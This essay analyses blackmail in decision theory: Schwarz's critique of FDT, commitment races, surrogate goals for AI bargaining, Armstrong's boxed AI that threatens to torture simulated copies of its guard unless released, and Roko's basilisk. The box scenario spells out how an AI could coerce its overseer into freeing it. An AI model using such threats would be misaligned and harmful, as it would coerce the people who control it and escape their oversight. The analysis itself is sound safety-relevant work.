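In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that it can be better to be someone who refuses. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald exposed her, both would suffer, so he would do better to pay. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew that he would expose her however much it hurt him, she would leave him alone. Schwarz concludes that Donald would be better off if he were irrational, but that exposing her would still not be rational.

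Schwarz also considers a demand for just $1, which the target can pay once to avoid ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the target is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so she can't gain a reputation by refusing. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because although her policy may have made the threat unlikely, she has already been threatened and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

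One of Schwarz's readers objected that an FDT agent might well pay a demand this small. The formula partly supports this objection. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. But Schwarz replied, correctly, that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusal and still make the occasional mistake. His opponents therefore have to defend refusing to pay $1 in that situation.

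Yudkowsky and Soares would defend refusing with their argument that if it is rational to commit to refusing in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had. They add that agents who predictably do this tend to do better. Schwarz replies that the result depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes people whom the blackmailer left alone. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept.

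Another objection is that FDT rests on a delusion, since Asha can't change a prediction that Victor has already made. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty, because in a deterministic world a CDT agent can take only one action, yet she chooses by imagining that she takes others. This is a fair answer to the charge that FDT agents misunderstand causation. But it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because it gives someone who is holding the letter no reason to care how refusers do on average.

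Another reader proposed that the person reading the letter may not be real. She may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction of what his target would do, and if she refuses, she probably does. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer is an ordinary one who works from notes.

Self-locating uncertainty strengthens this reply if Victor predicts by running a conscious simulation of Asha. Suppose that Asha follows CDT, that the simulated Asha wants the real one to keep her money, and that Victor's predictions are perfect. If Asha expects to pay, she reasons that refusing saves the real Asha $1,000 if she is the simulation, but costs $999,000 if she is real. She therefore pays unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she is simulated. If she expects to refuse, she knows that the real Asha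 would never receive a letter, so she concludes from the letter that she is the simulation, and refuses. Both policies are consistent with CDT, so uncertainty about being simulated doesn't reliably protect her from blackmail, although it easily leads a CDT agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin herself and the blackmailer than submit, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her. In Mechanical Blackmail, her satisfaction at refusing would have to be worth more than $999,000. Such an agent also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of whether they will pay, while an FDT agent pays him $1,000.

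### Who commits first

Victor would like to commit to threatening everyone if Asha would respond by paying. Asha would like to commit to always refusing if Victor would respond by leaving her alone. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, each loses $1,000,000.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this gives each side a reason to hurry. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether somebody created their present options by behaving badly. He calls them bullies because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

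The race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. An agent can be first even if she commits centuries later, as long as the other agent takes her commitment into account before making his own. Choosing policies before making any observations therefore doesn't end the race. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and someone who hurries may not think them through first. He once resolved to choose this way himself, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He is mainly concerned about AI systems, which could make binding commitments more easily than people by altering their own code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

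A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev shows how a UDT agent can lose such a race. A human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 by reasoning less about the agent than it does about him. The agent refuses blackmail when the blackmailer's decision depends on the agent's policy, but this human would have written 9 whatever that policy was.

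A target who can randomise has a less dangerous policy than always refusing. If Asha pays with probability 0.998, Victor loses $1,002 on average by sending the letter, so he should leave her alone. If he sends it anyway, she expects to lose $2,998, rather than the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. This works against a blackmailer who knows her policy before he commits, but not against one who has already committed to the threat because he expected her always to pay.

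The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) initially argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by finishing its commitments before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is only that the proposed solution might prevent a disaster when the two sides' commitments conflict slightly.

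### Telling a threat from an offer

Refusing all threats and considering all offers would be a convenient policy. Roughly, a threat leaves its target worse off than she would otherwise have been, and an offer leaves her better off or lets her decline without loss. Applying the policy therefore requires a baseline, an account of what would otherwise have happened.

A case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit looks like the reverse of blackmail. Asha is dying in the desert, and she values her survival at $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A CDT agent wouldn't pay after reaching the city, so the driver leaves her behind. An FDT agent would pay, so he rescues her.

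The expected losses favour her much more here than in Mechanical Blackmail. With predictions that are 99 per cent accurate, a payer loses $10,990 on average and a non-payer loses $990,000. Paying is the better policy at any accuracy above about 50.03 per cent, because a payer loses only $1,000 when the driver predicts her correctly, and when he doesn't, she loses the same amount as anyone else he leaves behind.

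The driver's proposal is an offer when compared with being left in the desert with no driver coming. If people have a duty to rescue strangers for nothing, "pay or I leave you here" begins to sound like a threat. An FDT agent doesn't need to decide whether it is an offer or a threat if she knows how the driver treats people who won't pay. She should pay if he abandons them, and refuse if he would reluctantly rescue them for free.

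She can't always know this, and the other party may have arranged the baseline to his advantage. Suppose Boris is already running simulations of Asha that suffer, and proposes to stop if she builds the monument. If he began the simulations for research and would have run them anyway, this is an offer. If he began them because he expected her to build the monument to make him stop, it is a threat, and a policy of refusal might have prevented the suffering. The proposal is the same in both cases, so whether it is a threat depends on whether he would have run the simulations if people like Asha never gave in.

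Two parties may also disagree about what is fair, even without deception. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but use different standards to identify them. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

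Suppose Asha and Boris can divide 100 hectares, the land is worthless to both without a deal, and Boris can use at most 50 hectares. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Asha about 67 and Boris about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If Asha insists on 67 and Boris on 50, each is asking only for what they consider fair and sees the other as a bully. If both have committed to punishing bullies, they fight.

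### Bargaining without an agreed baseline

Researchers have recently tried to make such fights less damaging without first settling what is fair. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change in how the parties bargain that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with.

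In one method, renegotiation, each party keeps its original demand, but if the demands conflict, each proposes a settlement that is better for both than fighting, and they accept it if the proposals match. DiGiovanni reports that his 2024 paper with colleagues gives conditions under which each party would choose to renegotiate and would end up no worse off than if it had given in. In the land example, Asha would get at least 50 hectares and Boris at least 33. The conditions include assumptions about the parties' beliefs that he wants to relax or understand better.

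Another method, the surrogate goal, applies directly to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose Asha has an agent negotiate for her and gives it a strong wish that nobody delete a certain worthless file. If the agent gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against a simulation, Boris can threaten the file instead. He gets his monument just as often, and if the agent refuses, he deletes the file instead of torturing a simulation. For this to work, Boris must believe that the agent has this wish, and he must find the new threat slightly easier to carry out than the old one.

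Asha is no safer from extortion than before, but the extortion does less harm when it fails. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. For some settings, they find efficient ways to tell whether such an improvement exists, and for others they prove that the problem is computationally hard.

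DiGiovanni identifies two remaining difficulties. If the parties expect conflict to do little harm, they may demand more, and a party who foresees this may decline to take part. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent who has rushed to commit to refusing threats may be too late to adopt them.

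## A guard told that he may be one of a million simulations

In February 2010, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment in which the blackmailer holds simulations of the target hostage, then suggests that the target is one of them. Victor's target, by contrast, had no reason to think she existed only inside Victor's forecast. In Armstrong's experiment, an AI runs on a sealed computer and can reach the outside world only through a text terminal. Its guard, Dave, can release it by pressing a button. He is about to leave without pressing it when the AI makes a threat in three steps.

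The AI tells Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It says that every copy will start in his exact situation from five minutes ago, relive what he has experienced since, and be tortured only if that copy decides not to release the AI. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The first step gives Dave a reason to give in only if he cares about the copies, since they don't exist yet and he knows he isn't one of them. After the second step, what happens to each copy depends on its own decision, and a copy making that decision would have Dave's memories and see what he sees. The AI's question then gives even an indifferent guard a selfish reason to give in, because he doesn't know whether he is a copy himself, a kind of doubt called self-locating uncertainty.

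One of Armstrong's readers argued that Dave had to be the original, because the AI was still waiting for his reply and hadn't made any copies. But a copy would reason the same way and be wrong. The argument works if Dave knows that the AI never lies, a variant Armstrong also suggests, because an honest AI couldn't tell a copy that it hadn't made any copies yet.

Armstrong's wording can also leave Dave unable to settle on an answer, because the AI makes the copies only if the real Dave refuses. Suppose Dave follows CDT, cares only about himself, and expects any copies to decide as he does. If he expects to give in, he concludes that there will be no copies and that he is the real Dave, so he has no reason to give in. If he expects to refuse, he concludes that he is almost certainly a copy and can escape torture by giving in. A common retelling avoids both difficulties by having the AI say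 that it made the copies five minutes ago, and that they and the real guard are all reading the same message.

### The same rule from fear and from concern

In the retold version, suppose that there are N copies, that releasing the AI is 5,000,000 units bad for the real guard, and that each torture is 10 units bad for whoever undergoes it. Suppose also that Dave cares only about what happens to himself. If he follows Elga's principle of indifference, he thinks he is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 guards. A copy loses nothing by giving in, because its answer does not release the AI.

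```
Expected loss from giving in:   5,000,000 × 1/(N + 1)
Expected loss from refusing:    10 × N/(N + 1)
```

Both lines have the same divisor, so he should give in if 10N is greater than 5,000,000, that is, if there are more than 500,000 copies. With a million copies, he loses about 5 on average by giving in and about 10 by refusing.

Suppose that Dave is sure he is outside but gives a copy's suffering a weight w between 0 and 1. If he follows TDT, he decides as if he were choosing the copies' answers as well as his own. He loses 5,000,000 by giving in and 10wN by refusing, so he gives in if 10wN is greater than 5,000,000. His answer determines theirs only if each copy is also sure, mistakenly, that it is outside. If his confidence comes from evidence that only he has, the copies are running a different computation and may decide differently.

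| Guard | Gives in if | With a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and unsure which guard he is | 10N > 5,000,000 | Gives in |
| Sure he is outside, w = 1 | 10N > 5,000,000 | Gives in |
| Sure he is outside, w = 0.2 | 2N > 5,000,000 | Refuses |
| Sure he is outside, w = 0 | Never | Refuses |

The top two rows agree because the number of guards is fixed. The selfish guard averages the losses over everyone he might be, while the fully concerned guard adds them up. The average is just the total divided by a constant, so both methods favour the same choice. The selfish guard can reach it by following CDT, but the concerned guard needs TDT or EDT.

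Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's post, worried that someone bargaining with an AI that cares about simulated people could extort it by threatening to torture them, but couldn't do the same to an AI that wants only paperclips. Other readers replied that threatening to destroy paperclips would work on the second AI.

The selfish calculation assumes that Dave minds the AI's release only if he is the guard outside. If he would mind it whichever guard he was, he resembles the Dr. Evil who wanted the Earth destroyed whichever man he was, and TDT again makes him harder to threaten. He then loses 5,000,000 for certain if he gives in. If he still doesn't care about the other guards' pain, he loses at most 10 by refusing, however many copies there are, so he refuses. One reader saw the whole case roughly this way, as a question of whether Dave is willing to be tortured to keep a dangerous AI from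 escaping.

### A guard who always resets the machine

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so would never find himself in one. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know he was going to switch it off, so it would gain nothing by making the threat or carrying it out.

Unlike most blackmailers, Armstrong's AI can find out in advance whether its threat will work, by seeing how the simulations it holds hostage respond. If a million accurate copies of Dave refuse, the real Dave will refuse too. Another reader noted that an AI with such good simulations could test messages on them until it found one that persuaded Dave, and wouldn't need to threaten him.

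Dai pointed out that resetting the machine might come too late. If Dave is the original, the AI may already have watched its copies decide and tortured them. Whether it has had time depends on how fast they run. If they run in step with Dave, his pressing the real button stops the torture almost as soon as it starts. To fit a thousand years of torture into the minute before he presses it, the AI would have to run every copy about 526 million times faster than real time. It could run them more slowly if it had started the simulations long before.

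Yudkowsky then clarified that an AI able to forecast his answer has no reason to begin the torture, and that he wasn't relying on stopping it in time. As in Victor's case, this protects the target only if the forecasts are accurate enough. If Dave gives a million copies full weight, the loss is 10,000,000 if he refuses and 5,000,000 if he complies. Refusing is then the better policy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

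Yudkowsky thought it obvious that one should ignore blackmail and respond to offers that benefit both sides, but admitted that he didn't know how to derive this from TDT or UDT. The post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his later argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it can always behave like one, and nobody gains by threatening a rock. He makes an exception for an opponent who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of choosing. An AI that tortures copies of every guard who refuses is such an opponent.

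To influence Dave, such an AI has to convince him that it has bound itself to do this, so he has good reason to avoid its evidence. One reader suggested that he refuse to look at any proof, which he probably couldn't check anyway. Another replied that the AI might already have committed to torturing him for not looking. But Dave would have to learn of that commitment too, and it isn't clear why he should believe in it without seeing proof.

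If an AI enjoys torture and would have tortured the copies anyway, its proposal to stop is an offer, as Boris's was with his research simulations. But the AI might have changed itself to enjoy torture so that its threats would later pass for offers. Dave would then need to know why it enjoys torture, which he is unlikely to find out through a text terminal.

### Simulating people who resemble the guard

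A reader replied to Yudkowsky that the AI could simulate many people who were very like him but wouldn't press the reset button. The reader conceded that this wouldn't make Yudkowsky likely to be one of them. If he is certain to press the button and they are certain not to, he can tell from his decision that he is not in a simulation. Under TDT, he also has no control over their decisions, because their reasoning differs from his in the way that matters.

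A threat to torture only those who refuse also doesn't put these people at risk, because none of them will refuse. The AI would instead have to threaten to torture them if the real guard refuses, as in the first step of Armstrong's case. That threat can influence him only if he cares about people who resemble him, and the AI can't learn from their answers whether he does.

Another reader designed a version in which the simulated beings need not resemble the guard. The AI threatens that if the real guard refuses, it will simulate several million beings of any kind, make each of them face the same threat, and torture them all whatever they answer. A guard who follows CDT ignores this, because if he is one of these beings, nothing he says will help him. A guard who follows TDT also ignores it if the simulated beings reason differently from the real guard.

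A selfish guard who follows EDT may find the threat more troubling. If he refuses, he learns that the real guard refused, since he is either the real guard or a simulation created only because of that refusal. He should then conclude that he is almost certainly a simulation awaiting torture. If he agrees, he may still be the real guard, in a world with no simulations.

How much this improves his prospects depends on whether halfers or thirders are right, a question the reader left aside. Suppose there will be a million simulations if the real guard refuses, and that he and each simulated being have a 50% chance of agreeing. A halfer who agrees should then think he has a 2 in 3 chance of being the real guard, while a thirder who agrees should think the chance is only 1 in 500,001. With the losses assumed earlier, even the halfer should refuse, because agreeing reduces his expected loss from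 torture from about 10 to about 3.3 but gives him a 2 in 3 chance of losing 5,000,000.

A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* later described a version of this threat that involves no message. The target only thinks about a future AI that may have created many observers who reason much as he does but are more likely to comply. The commenter suggests that if the target decides to refuse, he could take that decision as evidence that he is one of the simulations the AI will punish.

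If the simulations are more likely to comply than the real guard, however, refusing is some evidence that he is real, though it may be too weak to reassure him. Suppose he knows that there are a million simulations, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and that the real guard has a 90 per cent chance. About 100,000 simulations will refuse, so if he refuses, his chance of being real is only about 1 in 111,000. An imperfect simulation can therefore make a selfish person afraid, as long as some of the simulated people also refuse.

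### Rewarding simulations that refuse

One of Armstrong's readers proposed that Dave respond with simulations of his own. Dave would resolve that, if he ever built a superintelligent AI that did what he wanted, he would have it simulate vast numbers of guards in his present situation and give each one who refused to release the AI a surprise party and then a blissful life. The confined AI has perhaps a cubic metre of hardware, whereas the later one might have much of a galaxy and could run far more simulations, so Dave should think he is far more likely to be heading for a party than for torture.

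With a million copies facing torture, 500,000 copies who each gain 10 units by refusing would make a selfish Dave indifferent between his options. But he can't be sure he will ever create them. Suppose he gives himself a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a trillion. If he is a thirder, he counts this as a billion rewarded copies, and he will refuse if the reward is more than 0.005 units. If he is a halfer, his credence in being one of them can't exceed 1 in 1,000, so the reward has to be worth about 5,000 units, which is 500 times as good as the torture is bad.

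The proposer accepted that the plan wouldn't help anyone who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness. Another reader noted that Dave would have to release at least one AI to carry out the plan. He would also have to keep his resolution after the danger had passed, when a galaxy full of parties would do nothing for the real Dave. A CDT agent wouldn't keep it, but a UDT agent might if making and keeping the resolution were part of the best policy.

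Dave has one advantage because he needs his galaxy only in futures where the confined AI fails, and in those futures the AI may never have the resources to compete. But the AI can say that it will escape some other way and then simulate even more guards, which starts the competition to create brains that Elga worried about. If Dave counts copies he has only promised himself to make, he needs a reason not to count the ones the AI promises to make.

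### Whether the AI can simulate him at all

Dave has told the AI very little about himself. Several readers objected that nobody, however intelligent, could reconstruct a person's brain from a short conversation on a text terminal. One compared this to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. If Dave is outside, this is a good reason to think the AI has no accurate copies of him, and so can't run them to forecast his decision.

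Dave's memories are not conclusive evidence that he is outside the simulation. The AI could have invented a guard with a childhood and a terminal, and that guard would find his memories as convincing as Dave finds his own. But the same possibility weakens the threat. Dave believes that a computer could run a million minds because of what he has learned about computers. If he is an invented guard, the AI may have made up those facts too. His worry is then closer to the worry that one is a brain in a vat than to Dr. Evil's, and Elga's principle doesn't apply to it.

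One reader suggested that Dave could test whether he is real by challenging the AI to cause him a minute of physical pain, which it could do only if he were simulated. If he feels nothing, he still can't conclude that he is real. An AI that wants its copies to share the real guard's uncertainty can't hurt them before they decide, since pain would reveal that they are simulated. Forcing a copy to consent also wouldn't help the AI, because that wouldn't open the real box.

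In another reader's version of the threat, a human says he will imagine someone's whole life, up to a request for $100, and then imagine torturing them if they don't pay. Hardly anyone would pay, because people don't think that imagining a person creates one who can suffer. The AI's threat deserves more attention only if Dave has independent evidence of what its hardware can do.

Let c be the probability Dave gives to the AI's claim that it is running N copies. If he is a selfish thirder, he gives in when 10cN is greater than 5,000,000. A guard who is sure he is outside and gives the copies full weight follows the same rule. With a million copies, both give in if c is above one half. A selfish halfer gives in only if he is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the copies exist, because otherwise he is too likely to be the only guard. So when Dave is unsure whether the copies exist, fear for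 himself and full concern for them lead to the same rule only if he reasons as a thirder.

The more copies the AI claims to be running, the smaller the chance Dave should give its claim. The computer in front of him has limited power, and he has less reason to believe that it is running 100 million conscious minds than that it is running one million. If he kept the chance at 1 per cent whatever the number, the thirder's rule would have him refuse when the AI claimed a million copies but give in when it claimed 100 million, so the AI could make up for weak evidence by claiming more copies. Readers compared this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no evidence makes a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying.

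## Roko's basilisk and the punishment of reconstructed people

In July 2010, five months after Armstrong's scenario appeared, Roko Mijic described a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet. Unlike Armstrong's AI, which had to send Dave a message to frighten him, this one doesn't need to send anything. Roko, then an intern at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), posted the idea on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

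### Roko's objection to a benevolent AI

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed building a very powerful AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Roko argued that even an AI like this might do something terrible. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could save most of them would have good reason to want to exist sooner. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them, because donors who foresaw the punishment would give more.

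Roko thought donors like himself were the ones in danger. People who ignored the problem would live in a world of plenty, while the less generous half of the donors might live in hell. A donor who gave more out of fear would show that threats worked on her, making the AI even more likely to target her. Roko called this unjust, but thought it was the sort of injustice that utilitarian reasoning supports.

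Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, quotes a commenter who told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not let the AI punish people who were trying to reduce the risk. Bensinger explains that "if we build this AI, it will punish us" can be a reason to obey the AI or a reason not to build it, and that many later writers assumed Roko wanted people to obey.

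According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko also suggested a cheap way for worried donors to escape punishment. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so a donor could buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolve to give away any winnings, and rely on winning in some branch. But lotteries pay out less on average than the tickets cost, so an AI that accepted this would gain very little from its threat.

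### The ban and the later versions

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post with a comment calling him an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018) dates the comment to 24 July, the day after the post. Yudkowsky then deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong until October 2015. Many outsiders concluded that he believed Roko's argument, but he later wrote that he had always thought it obviously wrong that a CEV-based AI would torture people. He said he had feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Roko had also said that somebody at the institute was having nightmares about the scenario. The ban drew attention to the argument and made it hard for LessWrong users to explain that most of them rejected it. In 2022, a user replying to *Where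 can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* blamed RationalWiki for spreading the story to journalists. In a 2016 survey of 1,606 people connected with LessWrong, 8.8 per cent said the basilisk had made them anxious, and another 11.8 per cent said it had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

In the passage usually quoted from Roko's post, the AI punishes "potential donors", and the passage doesn't mention copies. If the donors are still alive when the AI arrives, it can punish them in person, which raises no question of personal identity. The passage doesn't settle whether Roko also had simulations in mind. In RationalWiki's paraphrase of the post, the AI simulates people to predict their behaviour and then punishes the simulations. The same article states that Roko didn't use Armstrong's idea that the reader might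 already be a simulation. Both claims could be true, because an AI could punish a simulation of someone who was sure she was the original.

Later retellings center on the copy. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020) describes an AI that threatens to clone people and torture the clones. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) quotes a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI threatens to torture a perfect copy of the reader's mind for billions of subjective years. Chivers explains that the copy is supposed to be, in essence, the reader. Copies let the AI threaten people who will die before it exists, but the threat then depends on what those people think about personal identity.

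### Alice and Bob

The argument is easier to examine with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows how he will treat her if she leaves him money and how he will treat her if she doesn't. The argument then needs these premises:

1. Bob will exist and will be able to punish people for what they did before he existed. (A forecast.)
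2. Bob's goals are better served if Alice gives more. (A claim about his values.)
3. Alice can work out whether Bob is an agent who punishes. (Decision theory: his policy can influence her only if she can predict it.)
4. Bob will punish her if she doesn't give, even though this can't change what she did. (Decision theory.)
5. Alice gives if she expects to be punished for not giving. (Decision theory.)
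6. If Alice is dead, Bob can make a reconstruction of her, a copy based on records or inference. (A forecast.)
7. Alice should fear the reconstruction's pain as her own. (Personal identity.)
8. The punishment is worse for Alice than losing the money. (A claim about her values.)

If all eight premises are true, Bob has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing, and Alice has a reason to give. If Alice will still be alive, the argument doesn't need premises 6 and 7. Roko also argued, as an objection to CEV, that an AI built to serve humanity's considered values would behave like Bob.

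If Alice is certain about Bob's code, she should give even under CDT, because refusing would cause Bob to punish her later. Popular accounts often claim, wrongly, that the threat works only on people who accept TDT. Bob is the one who needs an unusual decision theory. If he follows CDT, he sees that Alice has already made her choice and that punishing her would achieve nothing. Alice can see from his code that he won't punish her, so the threat doesn't work.

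If Bob follows UDT, he can treat Alice's expectations as depending on his policy, because she worked them out from his code. If he follows TDT, his answer depends on whether he takes her refusal as given, the same difficulty that arose with Asha and the blackmail letter. So it isn't obvious that Bob should punish even under TDT, the theory people usually blame for the basilisk.

As in Victor's case, if Bob's decision to punish depends on whether people like Alice give in, a policy of refusing all such threats would remove his reason to punish.

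### Why the reconstruction has to be Alice

Dr. Evil could fear for himself without any theory of personal identity because, for all he knew, he was already Dup. Alice, however, is in the same position as Asha before Boris's scan. If Bob reconstructs Alice as she was at the end of her life, she can fear the copy's pain as her own only if she thinks she will become the copy.

Alice's death puts her out of Bob's reach if a person is her body, but it offers little protection under pattern identity. Unlike Boris's five-year-old scan of Asha, a reconstruction that begins from Alice's last moment continues her whole life, so its first experience would feel to her like waking up. Under Nozick's rule, death could be a disadvantage, because no living Alice remains to be a closer continuer than the reconstruction.

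RationalWiki objects that the copy will by definition experience something Alice didn't, so it may not count as a copy of her. This objection is weak, because people expect to have new experiences tomorrow and don't conclude that tomorrow's pain will be somebody else's.

They also make the stronger objection that Bob may not be able to reconstruct Alice. He would need an enormous amount of information, much of it no longer in existence, and recovering it would mean reversing entropy. Unlike Boris, who could record Asha's brain directly, Bob has to infer Alice's mind from whatever she left behind. According to the same article, some LessWrong users took the possibility of being reconstructed seriously enough to try to erase evidence about themselves.

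Suppose the surviving records leave 20 independent yes-or-no facts about Alice's mind undecided. Then 1,048,576 possible people fit the records. If Bob picks one of them at random, he has less than a one in a million chance of getting every fact right. If he instead creates all of them, one will match her exactly. But with 300 undecided facts, there are about 2 × 10^90 candidates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

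Bob may not need an exact match. Alice has forgotten most of the everyday events in her life and is still herself, and Parfit treats psychological connection as a matter of degree. If Bob gets her character, main memories and intentions right, a believer in pattern identity may not care that he invented the rest. But private thoughts make up a large part of a person's mental life and often leave no record. Bob could fill the gaps with plausible inventions, with no way to check them, and the resulting copy might convince Alice's friends while sharing little of her actual psychology.

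RationalWiki's editors argue that if Bob simulates Alice accurately, he will see that she refuses acausal blackmail and know that punishing her is pointless. If the simulation doesn't show this, they argue, it isn't accurate enough to be her. This works against a blackmailer who relies on simulating his target, but Bob can find out from bank records whether Alice gave any money, without a simulation. He might also copy her memories and character fairly well and still misjudge how she would respond to one strange argument.

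RationalWiki raises the possibility that an AI like Bob, able to reconstruct the dead for punishment, could also reconstruct the people it was too late to save. If a reconstruction is the original person, those 150,000 deaths a day are less of a loss, and Bob has less reason to torture people to speed up his creation, especially if reconstruction is easy. He still has some reason, because people suffer while they wait and humanity might die out before anyone builds him.

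### When the reconstruction is only someone similar

Suppose the reconstruction is a different person who resembles Alice. West Coast Stat Views argues that people who fear the basilisk are afraid that a character based on them will suffer in a computer simulation. It accepts that the thought that such characters could be conscious may be unsettling, but doesn't see why it should matter that one of them has your name.

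If Alice cares only about herself and doesn't regard the simulation as herself, the threat gives her no reason to donate. But RationalWiki goes too far in saying that the premise becomes meaningless whenever she doesn't identify with the simulation. Suppose donating would make Alice 10 units worse off, and the punishment would make whoever undergoes it 1,000 units worse off. If she weighs a stranger's suffering more than a hundredth as heavily as her own, she has a reason to donate. Roko's targets were donors to a cause that mostly benefits strangers, so many of them might care that much.

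However, the threat no longer depends on resemblance, because Bob could threaten to torture anyone and doesn't need records of Alice. If she cares about strangers, she also has to consider the other people he would torture. If there would be 10,000 of them and her money raises the probability of his arrival by more than 1 in 10,000, giving adds more expected victims than the one it saves. She might still give because of the lives Bob would save, but that reason doesn't depend on the threat.

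### When she may already be the reconstruction

Bob could also reconstruct Alice's life from some point before her decision and let her decide again. Alice would then have self-locating uncertainty, and her fear would no longer depend on whether the reconstruction was the same person as the original Alice, who died long ago. The reconstruction wouldn't have to be accurate. Bob could invent a woman with a false past and have her read about the basilisk.

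Suppose Alice is selfish, and let r be her credence that she is already living in a reconstruction in which Bob will torture her if she does not give. If she gives, she loses 10 units whether she is real or simulated, because giving away her income makes her equally poor in both cases. Dr. Evil, by contrast, lost nothing by surrendering if he was Dup. If Alice refuses, her expected loss is 1,000 × r units, so under CDT she should give if r is above 1 per cent.

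Alice has much less reason than Dr. Evil to give r a high value. Nobody trustworthy has told her that a copy exists, so Elga's principle doesn't apply. She must first estimate how likely anyone is to run such a reconstruction and torture its occupant for refusing. Other future beings might reconstruct her for kinder reasons. For example, LessWrong users have discussed "rescue simulations", in which a benevolent AI replays history and prevents the worst parts.

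Bob's motive is also no clearer in this version. A donation inside a reconstruction can't make him exist sooner, so he gains only if the thought that she might be in one influenced the original Alice.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky gave a longer reply on Reddit in 2014. His most obvious objection was that Bob gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Once Bob exists, Alice has already decided, and torturing her only uses up resources. Yudkowsky admitted that this is CDT reasoning. Someone who rejects CDT because it implies that people should betray their exact twins in the prisoner's dilemma can't simply rely on it here.

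Yudkowsky's next objection doesn't depend on CDT. Bob would most like Alice to believe that he punishes people, give him the money, and never find out that he was bluffing. Yudkowsky compared such a bluff to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma while the other player cooperates. Alice can rule out a bluff only if she knows an enormous amount about Bob.

Yudkowsky then argued that nobody has this knowledge. As far as he could tell, no human, including himself, could be blackmailed in this way even by trying. He also asked why anyone would try, since trying would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out his threats.

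These objections can be combined in a calculation. Let g be the probability that Alice gives if Bob is an agent who punishes, and h the probability that she gives if he isn't. Let G be what Bob gains from her money, and K what punishing her costs him. A policy of punishing benefits Bob if

```
(g − h) × G  >  (1 − g) × K
```

The left side is what he gains from his policy's influence on her, and the right side is what he expects to spend on punishment. The table uses G = 1,000 and K = 1.

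| What Alice knows or does | g | h | Bob's net gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads his code and gives only if he punishes | 1 | 0 | +1,000 |
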